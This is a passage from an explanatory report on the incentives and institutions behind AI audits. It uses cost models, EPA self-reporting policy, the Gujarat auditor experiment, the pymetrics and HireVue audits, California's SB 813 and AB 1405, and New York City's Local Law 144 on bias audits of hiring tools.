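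A legislature could change the company's decision by penalising it for not auditing. If the penalty is F and the chance of enforcement is s, the audit pays once sF exceeds $220,000. The penalty would have to exceed $2.2 million if the regulator catches one offender in ten, and $22 million if it catches one in a hundred.

However, a penalty for skipping the audit gives the company no reason to buy a good one. Suppose a superficial audit costs $20,000, finds 5% of faults and satisfies the law. The company loses only $15,000 on it, so it will choose this audit over the thorough one unless the law also sets a standard for audit quality.

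### When ignorance is cheaper

Extra liability for faults that a company knew about and didn't fix gives it a reason to fix what it finds, but can also discourage it from looking for faults.

Suppose the company still bears $6 million of the harm, but the repair now costs $5 million. If it doesn't know about the fault, its expected loss is $3 million. If it knows and does nothing, its loss should the fault come to light doubles to $12 million, and its expected loss rises to $6 million. Once it knows, its cheapest option is the $5 million repair, which is $2 million more than its expected loss if it had stayed ignorant.

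The audit has an 8% chance of putting the company in this position, which costs it $160,000 on average. With the $300,000 fee, the company loses an average of $460,000 on the audit. But the applicants and the company together would gain $100,000 on average, because the repair prevents an expected $10 million of harm.

If lawmakers removed the extra liability for known faults, an audit would cost a company only its fee, and a smaller penalty would be enough to make it audit, but the company would ignore any fault it found. Lawmakers who want both the audit and the repair need to penalise companies for not knowing about faults as well as for knowing about them and leaving them unrepaired. Confidentiality rules and legal defences for companies that test their systems address the same problem by reducing the legal risk of knowing about a fault.

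### Customers and insurers

A customer can make an audit worthwhile even when the company bears little of the harm. If one employer refuses to buy the hiring tool without an audit, and the contract would earn the company $250,000 in profit, that profit more than covers the $220,000 loss.

It is unclear how often customers insist on audits. One firm, Protofect, told NTIA that companies have few incentives to commission outside audits unless the law, their clients or their partners demand them. Raghavan and colleagues' 2019 review also suggests that customer demand was limited. Most of the hiring-assessment vendors it covered did not discuss compliance or adverse impact on their websites, and they would probably have said more about these topics if customers had been asking.

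Another commenter told NTIA that if the market affects audits at all, it probably favours lax ones. An employer who wants a certificate for its files has little reason to pay for an audit that might find problems, and often can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The applicants it rejects would care how thorough the audit was, but they aren't the customers.

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive to audit. Suppose an insurer covers $16 million of the $20 million loss. The company bears the other $4 million, so its expected loss from an unfixed fault is $2 million, exactly the cost of repair, and it gains nothing from finding the fault. But the audit reduces the insurer's expected payout by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × $16 million, or $640,000. If the insurer takes that amount off the premium of a company that audits and repairs, the company again gains $340,000.

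The insurer can offer this discount only if it can judge the audit and check that the company made the repairs. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists easier insurance among the benefits of an audit, which is a reason to expect discounts but doesn't show that insurers give them.

### Reputation and bad publicity

Fear of bad publicity encourages companies to audit, because they expect to lose more if a fault goes unfixed. An interviewee in a study by Deng and colleagues said that public pressure had led their company to start involving users in audits. In 2021, after the dispute over its image-cropping software, Twitter held a contest for users to find biases in the software.

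But an audit can cause bad publicity, a risk raised by six of the 12 interviewees. One described users who looked for the worst thing a model could do and "made it into a story for social media" instead of reporting it to the company. Another said such fears were a major reason their company was still trying out user audits on a few products. The interviewee whose company had started auditing under public pressure said an audit report would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us".

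An audit that makes faults more likely to become public is worth less to the company. Suppose involving users creates a 3% chance of a news story that costs the company $10 million, whether or not it repairs the fault. That adds $300,000 to the expected cost of the audit and leaves a gain of only $40,000 in the first example. An internal audit avoids most of this risk. But 10 of the 12 interviewees had already tested products within their own teams, and many turned to users because those tests had missed problems. One team, for example, had no members who spoke the language its product handled.

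Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from computer security, in which people who find a fault report it privately and give the company a fixed period to repair it before they publish. Users can still put pressure on the company if it does nothing. This works best for faults with a clear repair, since a company and its users may not agree on whether a biased model is fixed.

### Secrets and delay

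Outside auditors may also learn information useful to competitors. One interviewee's managers worried that user audits would reveal their models' weaknesses to rivals. Another interviewee said their company worried about falling behind in the competition to build large language models if it told users too much about its own. These worries apply less to commissioned auditors who sign confidentiality agreements, but those agreements also limit what the public can learn.

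The delay from an audit may cost a developer more than the auditor's fee. Suppose two rival developers each expect to gain $340,000 from a thorough audit, which takes four weeks. If only one audits, it releases its product four weeks after the other and loses $400,000 of profit to that rival. The table shows each company's gain compared with neither auditing.

| | Rival audits | Rival doesn't audit |
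|---|---|---|
| **Company audits** | Company gains $340,000; rival gains $340,000 | Company loses $60,000; rival gains $400,000 |
| **Company doesn't audit** | Company gains $400,000; rival loses $60,000 | Neither gains anything |

Each company does better by skipping the audit, whatever its rival does, but if both skip it, each ends up $340,000 worse off than if both had audited. This prisoner's dilemma explains how managers can sincerely want every developer to audit but skip their own audits. The dilemma disappears if the audit takes three weeks, because falling behind would then cost $300,000, less than the company gains by auditing. A developer can also shorten the delay by starting the audit during development, as SMACTR recommends.

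A company in this position might welcome a law that binds its rivals too. Anthropic and other organisations told NTIA that the government should require red-teaming of models that might have dangerous capabilities. By contrast, OpenAI told the agency that voluntary commitments should be enough on some issues, including testing before release, and the Business Roundtable, which represents large American companies, wanted industry to assess itself.

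Developers may audit in the hope of preventing regulation, since a company that already tests its products can argue that a law is unnecessary. This motive weakens if a law becomes less likely. It also encourages visible activity more than thorough work, because legislators have as much trouble judging an audit as customers do.

### Who inside the company wants the audit

Interviews by Deng and colleagues suggest continuing disagreement within companies, which the formula leaves out because it treats a company as having one set of interests. Three of the 12 people interviewed worked on fairness on their own initiative, outside their official jobs. Five said that one reason to involve users was to collect evidence that would persuade others in the company to act. One explained that a business owner who ignores a data scientist's graphs may respond to a user's bad experience.

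Yet all 12 also said they needed clear numbers to get their findings accepted. When one researcher could give developers only "a complex story" and no percentage of dissatisfied users, a product manager called this distracting and counterproductive. Researchers may also need data on a minority group to get funding to study it, but lack that data because nobody has funded a study.

Eight of the 12 said that companies prioritize some users' complaints over others'. One said their business team would have to put a concern raised by a large group at a major research institute ahead of the same concern from a single user at a community college. That order makes sense for protecting the company's reputation, which the institute can damage more, but much less sense for finding out who is being harmed.

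The people interviewed were probably more enthusiastic about auditing than most of the industry. All were in the United States, most worked for large companies, and all cared about the problem. If even they had trouble getting support, employees elsewhere may have more. The interviews covered only audits that involve users, which carry more risk of publicity than a private audit by specialists.

### What companies did after promising

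In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models internally and externally, protect them from theft, reward outsiders who reported problems, and publish information about capabilities and risks. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

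In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 363 of the 480. The whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals.

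| What the company had published evidence of | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reporting its model's capabilities | 16 |
| Reporting uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
| Testing for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Giving its trust and safety team enough resources or authority | 2 |
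| Running a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |

Every company described what its model could do, which also serves as advertising. Far fewer published evidence of work that was expensive or that limited their own freedom. The average score for protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report problems was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues found the low score for rewards surprising, because a company that wants such reports has good reason to advertise the reward. The fear of publicity that Deng and colleagues' interviewees described may partly explain it.

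A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything, and it might reasonably keep quiet about how it protects its model weights. Some scores were also generous. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such products received full marks. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

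A high score doesn't prove that the promise changed anything either. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies, but they might have done most of this work without the White House. Inflection, the only one of the first seven signatories outside the Forum, scored 37%, so signing early doesn't seem to have been enough to produce a high score.

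The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific, apply only to companies whose business they fit, and require a public report after a set period, such as six months. Such a report could also show what the companies had changed because of the commitment. The scores only run to the end of 2024, so they do not cover the system cards that developers published in 2026.

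### The same choice in pollution control

Companies faced this choice over pollution decades earlier. Coors Brewing Company carried out an expensive review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. It told the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, note that the state would never have known about the vapour if Coors hadn't looked for it.

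Pfaff and Sanchirico built a model to explain why ordinary fines lead companies to audit too little. In one of their examples, a regulator has a 15% chance of detecting a harm the company hasn't investigated, but a 30% chance if the company has investigated it, because the investigation leaves documents and witnesses.

Suppose the harm is $1 million. The regulator wants a company that knows about the harm to spend up to $1 million to prevent it, so the expected fine should be $1 million. With a 30% chance of detection, the fine has to be $3.33 million. But a company that hasn't investigated has only a 15% chance of paying it, so its expected fine is $500,000. If the repair would cost $600,000, the company loses less by not investigating, although the repair would prevent $1 million of harm. If the repair would cost $1.2 million and isn't worth making, investigating doubles the company's expected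 fine.

If the fine doubled for everyone, a company that hadn't investigated would expect to pay the full $1 million. But a company that had investigated would expect to pay $2 million, and might spend nearly that much to prevent $1 million of harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico conclude that the fine has to depend on whether the company investigated. In this example, it should be $3.33 million for a company that did and $6.67 million for one that didn't.

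A regulator usually can't see how hard a company looked for harm, so one paper proposes using clues, such as how the regulator found the harm. Suppose a revealing document plays a part in 70% of cases against companies that investigated and 20% of cases against those that didn't. For a harm of $1 million, the regulator could charge $1.33 million when it finds such a document and $8 million when it doesn't, and both kinds of company would expect to pay $1 million. (The paper gives the lower fine as a third of the harm, but the calculation works only if it is one and a third times the harm.) Charging less when there is a revealing document is nearly the reverse of the Ford Pinto verdict, in which the company's own crash tests helped to raise the damages.

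Another proposal, "inverse negligence", adds a penalty for harms that the company would have repaired if it had known about them. For the hiring tool, a court would charge the company more if the career-gap problem was cheap to fix and the company never looked for it. This punishes ignorance without discouraging repairs, but the court has to estimate what the repair would have cost.

### What happened when self-reporting earned a discount

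The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced a policy in 1995, revised in 2000, that reduced fines for companies that reported their own violations. It cancelled the punitive part of a fine if the company discovered the violation through systematic auditing, reported it within 21 days, corrected it within 60, prevented a recurrence and cooperated with the agency. Companies that met the other conditions but found the violation some other way had that part reduced by 75%. The policy did not cover repeated violations or ones that could cause serious harm, and companies still had to pay back any money they had saved by breaking the rules.

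By October 1999, about 670 organisations had reported actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. The EPA presented this as a success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compares 137 self-reported cases, with about 3,400 violations, to cases that the EPA found through its ordinary enforcement.

The violations that companies reported themselves mostly involved missing paperwork and rarely pollution. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of these violations but only 17% of ordinary ones. The average fine, before any discount, was $5,674 per self-reported violation, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases.

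The structure of the discount may explain this. A company gains by reporting when its chance of being caught is larger than the share of the fine it would still have to pay. The telephone company GTE had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. The EPA cancelled $2.38 million of its fine and left $52,264 to pay, so GTE gained by reporting if it had more than about a 2% chance of being caught. A company that has saved a lot of money by not installing pollution controls gets a much smaller discount. If the EPA would cancel only 40% of the fine, the company gains by reporting only if its chance of being caught is more than 60%.

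Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this explanation against the alternatives. Paperwork violations may be easier to find, or companies may have confessed to small violations to distract attention from large ones. A company that reported illegal pollution also risked a private lawsuit, which the EPA could not prevent. Nobody knows how many companies audited themselves and fixed what they found without reporting it, which would also have been a good result.

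### Which companies kept their promises

Other studies are more favourable to self-reporting. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators inspected these companies less, and the improvement suggests that this was justified. A company that reports missing paperwork may still take the rules seriously.

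However, this doesn't apply to every company. In an earlier draft of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean records and none among those with a history of problems. A regulator that relaxes inspections for any company that reports its own violations would therefore be making a mistake with the ones that most need watching.

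In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep promises made without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

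These results fit the White House commitments well. The companies made their promises without an explicit penalty for breaking them, which should have helped, but nobody monitored them closely afterwards. The prisoner's dilemma also suggests that it might matter whether regulators watch competitors too, since a company that expects its rivals to cheat has more to lose by keeping its own promise.

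### How far the comparison holds

The basic problem in both fields is that looking for faults creates evidence that others can use against the company. The search can also be enormous. Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at its Texas facilities, and a developer of a general-purpose model has far more possible conversations to check.

But pollution law usually specifies what a company must measure and sets limits. Many AI faults have no such limit, and several organisations told NTIA that the lack of accepted standards was a reason not to require audits. A penalty discount for reporting violations is of little use to a developer that can't tell whether it has committed one. The discount would work better for a clear duty, such as reporting a serious incident, than for a vague one, such as avoiding unfair bias.

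The EPA could also reduce a company's punishment meaningfully because it controlled much of it. An AI developer may be more worried about private lawsuits, lost customers and bad press, which no regulator can waive. The Coors problem is therefore harder to solve for AI, even if an agency promises leniency.

The biggest difference is enforcement. The facilities that Short and Toffel studied had inspectors, a legal duty to comply and a record of past violations. Most AI developers have had nothing comparable, and journalists and academics can test only the products they can access. Without inspections, a company has less reason to report its own violations, and a regulator has no record to help it distinguish a careful company from one that reports only minor ones.

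## Can an auditor hired by the developer be relied on?

An auditor has a financial reason to please the developer that hires it. Suppose the hiring software company pays an outside firm $300,000 a year for an audit, of which $60,000 is profit. The company chose the firm and the product it would examine, controls what the firm's staff can see, and will decide next year whether to hire the firm again. If the firm fails the tool, it may lose the client, and with it $240,000 of profit over the next four years. If it passes a tool that should fail, it might lose $1 million in fines and other business, but only if someone finds out. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss from passing the tool is $50,000, much less than the $240,000 the firm may lose by failing it.

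Many auditors hired by a developer would still report honestly, out of professional pride or concern for their reputation. But a reputation for leniency can also bring in business from developers who want an easy pass.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best test of a remedy comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the more polluting factories must hire a certified auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories. They left 240 under the existing rules and made four changes for the other 233, chosen at random:

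- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of doing the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning the factory.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the existing rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

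| | Existing rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors reported as just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new rules greatly reduced false reporting but didn't end it. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules, and they reported more pollution at the factories covered by the new rules. So the better incentives seem to have changed how these firms behaved, rather than just attracting more honest firms.

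The effect on pollution was smaller and less certain. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference in average pollution. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

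The researchers made the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The effect of each change probably also depended on the others. In the hiring example, if re-checks raised the chance of discovery to 20%, the expected loss from a false pass would rise to $200,000, still less than the $240,000 the firm would lose by being honest. If someone other than the developer also assigned the auditors, the firm would no longer lose future work by issuing a failing report, so leniency would not be profitable.

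The Gujarat experiment had two features that AI auditing may lack. First, the regulator punished polluters, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to nearly one in ten of the factories. Many AI developers face no penalty for a bad audit result. Second, engineers could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. A second auditor can likewise recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a general-purpose model is safe.

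### Two audits of hiring software

Job applicants assessed by pymetrics play a set of games, and the company's software compares their results with those of the employer's best staff. Pymetrics said that every model it released met the four-fifths rule. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues explain in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that the company paid researchers at Northeastern University to check this claim in 2020.

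The researchers considered working for free, but worried that this would set a precedent that shut out auditors who couldn't afford to. Instead, pymetrics paid the university a grant before the team delivered its findings, so the company couldn't withhold the money over a bad result. The contract let the researchers publish unfavourable findings after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problems. The researchers kept their choice of tests secret from the company. Wilson has posted the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted version of the report in *Algorithm Audits*.

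The team read the source code and found that it applied the four-fifths rule correctly and didn't train models on applicants' race or sex. They tried to get a biased model past the company's checks by manipulating the data on existing employees, but failed. The software would have let a pymetrics employee release an untested model, but company procedure required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The team concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

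The audit was careful but narrow. Before starting, the researchers agreed not to challenge the company's choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They also didn't examine whether the games predict performance at work, which the four-fifths rule doesn't measure. They watched a live demonstration but largely trusted pymetrics to give them representative code and data.

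The HireVue audit was less technical. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, its ready-made assessments for students and recent graduates. ORCAA asked company staff, a customer and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the assessments could fail. It then reviewed HireVue's documents and agreed on a list of fixes.

ORCAA's audit did find a specific problem. HireVue sent about 5% of video answers to a human because they contained too little for the software to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue started scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap between groups in how often humans reviewed answers. ORCAA doesn't report whether the change helped minority candidates get jobs.

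ORCAA published no impact ratios for HireVue's assessments and relied on the company's own account of which repairs it had finished. ORCAA disclosed this, and also wrote that the audit was not comprehensive and excluded assessments built for particular customers.

HireVue's press release was less careful and made a finding about one group of products read like a finding about all of them. ORCAA had written of the ready-made products, "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue (2021) quoted this but replaced "The" with "[HireVue]". In an article that Low (2021) reposted, a critic who had seen the audit also accused the company of misrepresenting it.

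| | pymetrics | HireVue |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The company, through a university grant | The company |
| What the auditors examined | Source code, a sample of models and one full set of data | Documents and interviews about one use of the software |
| What they left out | Combinations of race and sex; whether the games predict job performance | Assessments built for particular customers; whether HireVue had completed its repairs |
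| What became public | Contract, budget, redacted report and academic paper | An eight-page description |
| What the company claimed | That it had passed a third-party audit | That its assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias |

HireVue's press release is audit-washing, which means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look sounder than it is. This can happen even when the auditor is honest, and ORCAA was frank in its report about the limits of its audit. The pymetrics audit was also narrow, but anyone could read what it had left out. The company would be audit-washing if it cited that audit as proof that its games identify good employees.

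Customers can catch a company overstating what an audit covered by comparing its claim with the audit's scope, but only if the company publishes both, and few employers will bother to check. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which examined early published audits of hiring software, concludes that auditing will not produce accountability on its own.

### Remedies and their costs

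The most direct way to copy the Gujarat experiment is for developers to pay into a shared fund, and for an independent body to choose auditors at random and pay them from it. But a careful developer can't create such a fund alone, and careless ones won't join unless the law requires it. Random assignment is also difficult when few people have the necessary skills, since an expert on hiring discrimination can't judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Without a fund, a developer could at least sign a multi-year contract with its auditor that it can't end because of a bad result.

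Under accreditation, an official body approves auditors and can withdraw its approval. Gujarat already had such a system, but its auditors still filed false reports because hardly anyone checked their work. The auditors needed particular degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Accreditation can also exclude academics and small non-profits that can't pay the fees or handle the paperwork.

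Guaranteed access would stop a developer from steering auditors away from problems, but it would increase the risk of leaks. Without it, even an independent investigator depends on the company's goodwill. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for METR's investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. This doesn't mean METR's findings were wrong, but few non-profits could have paid for the investigation themselves.

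An auditor's right to publish makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result or exaggerate a good one. But a company that expects publication may choose an easier question or skip the audit, and its engineers may tell the auditor less. A compromise would be to always publish the audit's scope, its conclusion and any access the company refused, but give the company time to fix faults before publishing the details. The pymetrics contract shows that a company will sometimes agree to most of this voluntarily.

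Government auditors don't depend on the developer for business, and a law can give them power to demand documents. But they may lack expertise or face political pressure, and they can't examine everything. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because state inspections seemed to be failing, and the regulator had about 20,000 factories to monitor. Direct government testing is more realistic for the few frontier developers than for every seller of hiring software. For other developers, officials could repeat a random sample of private audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

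Another proposal is to pay auditors for each fault they detect. Suppose, as before, that a thorough audit costs $300,000 and finds 80% of serious faults, while a superficial one costs $20,000 and finds 5%. If one product in ten has a serious fault, a thorough audit raises the chance of finding one by 7.5 percentage points. To cover the extra $280,000, the reward would have to exceed $280,000 / 0.075, or about $3.7 million per fault. If only one product in 50 has a serious fault, the reward would have to exceed about $18.7 million. Such rewards work worst for rare dangers, and they also tempt auditors to exaggerate minor problems.

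Gujarat's bonus avoided this difficulty by rewarding accuracy, so an auditor could earn it at a clean factory as well as a dirty one. For AI, whoever pays the auditors could secretly plant known faults in some test systems and base the auditors' pay on how many of them they report. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows what real faults look like.

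### A prototype for outside assurance

Even an independent auditor needs a method that others can repeat. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* presents a prototype of such a method, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The assessor first identifies the people responsible for each stage of a system's life, from deciding what problem it should solve to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews these people, as well as users and others the system affects, and collects data, code and documents.

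Next, the assessor grades many aspects of the system on a four-step scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". Each aspect gets one grade for how the organisation did the work and another for the result. For example, a team might carefully study how its tool would fit into an office's routine and still build one that disrupts it. The report ends with recommendations and one of four overall ratings. The lowest rating is for inadequate access, so a company that withholds evidence can't get a clean result by default.

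The researchers tried the method on a tool for labelling business documents, which a large private firm had already stopped using, and on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, and revised the method between the two. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views. The paper reports early evidence that the method is usable and that it finds problems specific to each system.

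The conditions of this test strongly favoured the method. The researchers applied it themselves and found the experts partly through their professional contacts. They interviewed no one from the communities the systems affect, although the method calls for it. They acknowledge that a real test of effectiveness would need a randomised study over several years. The method also doesn't specify who should choose and pay the assessor. The paper defines a "third party" as anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system, so an employee from another department might qualify.

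### What California's laws do

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

California's SB 813 creates an official designation, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write rules for granting and withdrawing it. A designated organisation may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The organisation must be free of the company's control and report each year on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence.

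AB 1405 creates a public register by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit that only tests a company's own promises may not be covered.

Registered auditors can't examine systems they helped to build or take on work if a financial interest would compromise their independence, though a reasonable fee doesn't count as such an interest. They can't staff an audit with anyone who worked on its subject for the company in the previous 12 months. The report must describe the audit's limits, including any gaps in access, which would make a selective quotation like HireVue's easier to expose. But the auditor only has to give the report to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish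 it.

An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor hoping for a well-paid position at an AI developer could apply the day after finishing.

Most of the safeguards in the two laws were already in place in Gujarat when auditors there were filing false reports. Developers still choose and pay their auditors, and neither law requires anyone to repeat a sample of audits. The agency can investigate when someone reports misconduct, and AB 1405 protects auditors' employees who report it. The agency can also add professional standards by regulation, which might let it introduce routine re-checks.

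### Are there enough standards and auditors?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". Citizen Portal reported that, at a hearing on an earlier version, the Chamber's representative said AI auditing has no objective standards and no professional system for judging auditors. She argued that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of uneven quality and create distrust. The final text only partly addresses this concern, because it requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where none exist, a registered auditor can use its own.

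Supporters replied that businesses couldn't function without audited financial statements and that a register was a good first step towards similar confidence in AI. The comparison is a little generous, since financial auditors have agreed accounting rules to apply. Still, standards could take a long time to appear if nobody has to describe their methods. AB 1405 makes each auditor file its procedures and the basis for any claims about their accuracy. The agency will publish these filings with trade secrets removed, so customers and researchers can compare methods. SB 813 also requires working groups on standards that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

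The shortage of auditors may be harder to solve, because registration could be expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency estimated an earlier version of the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The law lets the agency set fees up to its reasonable costs. If 100 auditors split that cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which a large accountancy firm could afford much more easily than a university team like the one that audited pymetrics. The agency could charge less, but the state would have to pay the difference.

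## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software and publish the results. The City Council passed the law in late 2021, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, twice delayed the start while writing the detailed rules. When enforcement began on July 5, 2023, the city became the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded.

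### What employers have to do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". These use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under DCWP's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human recruiter's.

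DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the duties of an employer that uses an AI hiring tool. Each year the employer must hire an independent auditor to check the tool for bias, and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer needn't offer one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

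The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. As Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argued in *Local Law 144* (2023), this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if men have 18 of the top 20 scores and the employer interviews only those 20 people, it selects 18% of men and 2% of women, a ratio of 0.11.

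DCWP can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and the fines can accumulate daily. According to *Null Compliance*, the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job advertisement. One violation a day would cost at most $547,500 a year. If the city counted each advertisement as a separate violation, an employer with 20 could owe nearly $11 million a year. Applicants can't sue under this law.

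The duties fall on employers because the city has no authority over software companies based elsewhere. But most employers rent their tools, so they don't have the code or training data that an auditor might want to see. Developers therefore often commission an audit and pass it on to customers. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers also post these audits on their websites. DLA Piper warns employers not to assume that a developer's audit meets the law's requirements. The employer pays the fine if it doesn't, so the law pressures developers only when their customers insist on a proper audit.

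### Publishing is compulsory, but passing is not

Local Law 144 requires employers to have their hiring software audited for bias, even if it is perfectly fair, and to publish the results and notify candidates. It sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require anyone to repair a tool after a bad result, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can still comply. Some early news coverage missed this. Gerchick and colleagues cite one report claiming that companies would have to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

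A low ratio may still be evidence of illegal discrimination under laws that other agencies enforce, such as the local discrimination law, which the city's Commission on Human Rights handles. Local Law 144 relies on publicity to change behaviour. In theory, applicants can avoid employers with biased tools, and the threat of lawsuits or federal enforcement encourages employers to buy fairer ones. But an applicant who reads an audit can't tell whether the tool is more biased than the employer's human recruiters, because employers don't have to measure the recruiters' bias.

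### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. The researchers drew employers at random from a list of companies that hired Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships, then added some already known to have published audits. The students searched as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings, and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. This turned up two more audits.

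Of the 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice. Only 11 had published both in a form that seemed to meet the law's requirements. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

Nobody knows how many of the employers used a covered tool, so these figures don't show that 95% of them broke the law. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. Professional jobs were overrepresented in the sample, and employers filling other kinds of jobs may use these tools more or less often.

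Even the published documents were hard to find. Employers put them in website footers, FAQs and pages of other legal notices. Students looking for them often gave up, after opening an average of 17 pages for a notice or 19 for an audit. Ordinary applicants, who may not know the law exists, are unlikely to do better.

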